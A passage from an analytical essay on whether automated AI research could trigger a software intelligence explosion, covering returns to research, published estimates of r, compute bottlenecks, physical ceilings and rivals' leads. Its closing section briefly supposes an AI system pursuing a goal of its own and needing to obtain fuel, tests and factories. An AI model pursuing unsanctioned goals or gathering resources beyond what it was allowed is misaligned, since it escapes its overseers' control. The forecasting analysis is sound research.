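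To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. If *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling also takes twice as much research, so the larger workforce finishes it in the same time. If *r* is above 1, the research needed less than doubles and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, it more than doubles and progress slows. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

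| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 54 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 3.4 years |

Research productivity can fall even when *r* is above 1. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort, so *r* for chips was about 5 even though research productivity fell eighteenfold. For the whole American economy, *r* was about 0.3. Progress in chips did not set off an explosion because making chips denser does not increase the number of engineers working on them.

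A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, points out that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Each doubling would then be harder than the last but still arrive sooner. This is the best reply to the claim that harder ideas must stop self-improving AI, and Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns can't rule out this possibility without a figure for *r* in AI software.

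But *r* can't stay above 1 forever. Suppose the part of a program that does the basic arithmetic runs at 50 percent of the hardware's maximum speed. Its speed can double only once more, and after that *r* for that part is zero, however much research people do. A computer of fixed size can also run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them is the best. A model in which intelligence becomes infinite has left out the ceiling.

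The value of *r* therefore determines whether progress speeds up, while the distance to the limit determines how long it could keep speeding up. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats *r* and the distance to the effective limits of software as separate inputs. It simulates AI doing the research with fixed computing power, starting from an initial speed-up when AI takes over. This is clearer than Bostrom's single denominator, although both inputs are still uncertain.

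### Current estimates

Tadepalli compares his estimate of *r* with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Davidson and Houlden. The table also includes the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Estimate | *r* | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
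| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | about 1 | none given | Language models |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models |

Of the five ranges, only the one for language models lies wholly above 1, so the data can't yet show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. Relying on Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

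Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question, which is whether progress is already feeding itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They put the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. The last quantity is about 6.5 if one measures capability by Epoch AI's index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

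Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. The 1.4- to twofold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself.

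However, the threshold depends heavily on the estimates used. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the returns are lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

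Cunningham and colleagues distinguish causes that can't be told apart from *r* alone. An AI system might greatly improve one part of a program but not another. If each part takes half of the computation, removing all the work in the first part only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. A low ceiling on the part that AI improves has the same effect. If *r* were measured during the spurt, it would be high but about to fall.

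Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, the research that AI systems produce per unit of computing power on tasks they can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power and the same number of AI researchers have to cover more tasks. Efficiency and capability therefore each need returns above 1. The value of 1.07 in the table is for efficiency, and he estimates 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

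Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. His more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. This makes the rate of efficiency progress useful for companies to measure, since knowing it would by itself remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

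Neither calculation fully accounts for the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the threshold for an explosion depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. If they can do so easily, the threshold is the usual *r* above 1. If they can't, extra AI researchers just wait for computers. With a fixed number of computers, an explosion then requires *φ* to be above 1, which means that past ideas help so much that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. Nothing in the history of other technologies suggests a *φ* that high. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power are inconclusive.

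### What a slowdown leaves open to rivals

A physical ceiling limits every designer in a field equally. After 2001, for example, even a brilliant engineer could save almost no more power on the two-level channel that Chung and colleagues studied. A company or state with superhuman AI gains almost nothing over its competitors at such a ceiling, and they can catch up while it barely improves. LONGi's record silicon cell is almost at its ceiling, but a maker of ordinary cells can still gain a great deal by copying it.

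This weakens any argument that superhuman intelligence would bring an overwhelming lead in every field. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Before accepting that warning for a particular weapon or defence, a forecaster would need to know how close the relevant performance measure is to its function bound.

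But a limit on one method doesn't limit a rival who uses another. Tandem solar cells have passed the ceiling for cells with one junction, and V.90 modems outran older ones by changing the channel. A designer who is better at forming new concepts is more likely to find such a route and overtake everyone still perfecting the old method. A rival can also win on quantity. Wind turbine builders can't pass the Betz limit, but a builder with cheaper steel can put up more turbines.

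The other inference concerns technologies that slowed because buyers would not pay for further improvement. A designer with different aims may value that improvement more. Airlines would not pay for faster flight, but air forces did, and some of their aircraft reached three times the speed of sound. Britain and France built Concorde partly for national prestige. A state preparing for war, or an AI system pursuing a goal that customers would not pay for, could find more room for improvement in such fields than in popular ones, where companies have already spent heavily on the easier ideas.

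A forecaster can look for these fields by checking whether research effort fell while each project still achieved as much as before, as seems to have happened with airliner speed. The evidence is weaker for antibiotics. Cheap generic copies made new ones unprofitable, but researchers may also have found the easier compounds first. A state that wanted a supersonic transport for reasons other than profit would still have to pay for the fuel, tests and factories, and an AI system would need some way to obtain them. The room for progress is also hard to estimate in advance, because an unfunded field produces few successes or failures to learn from.
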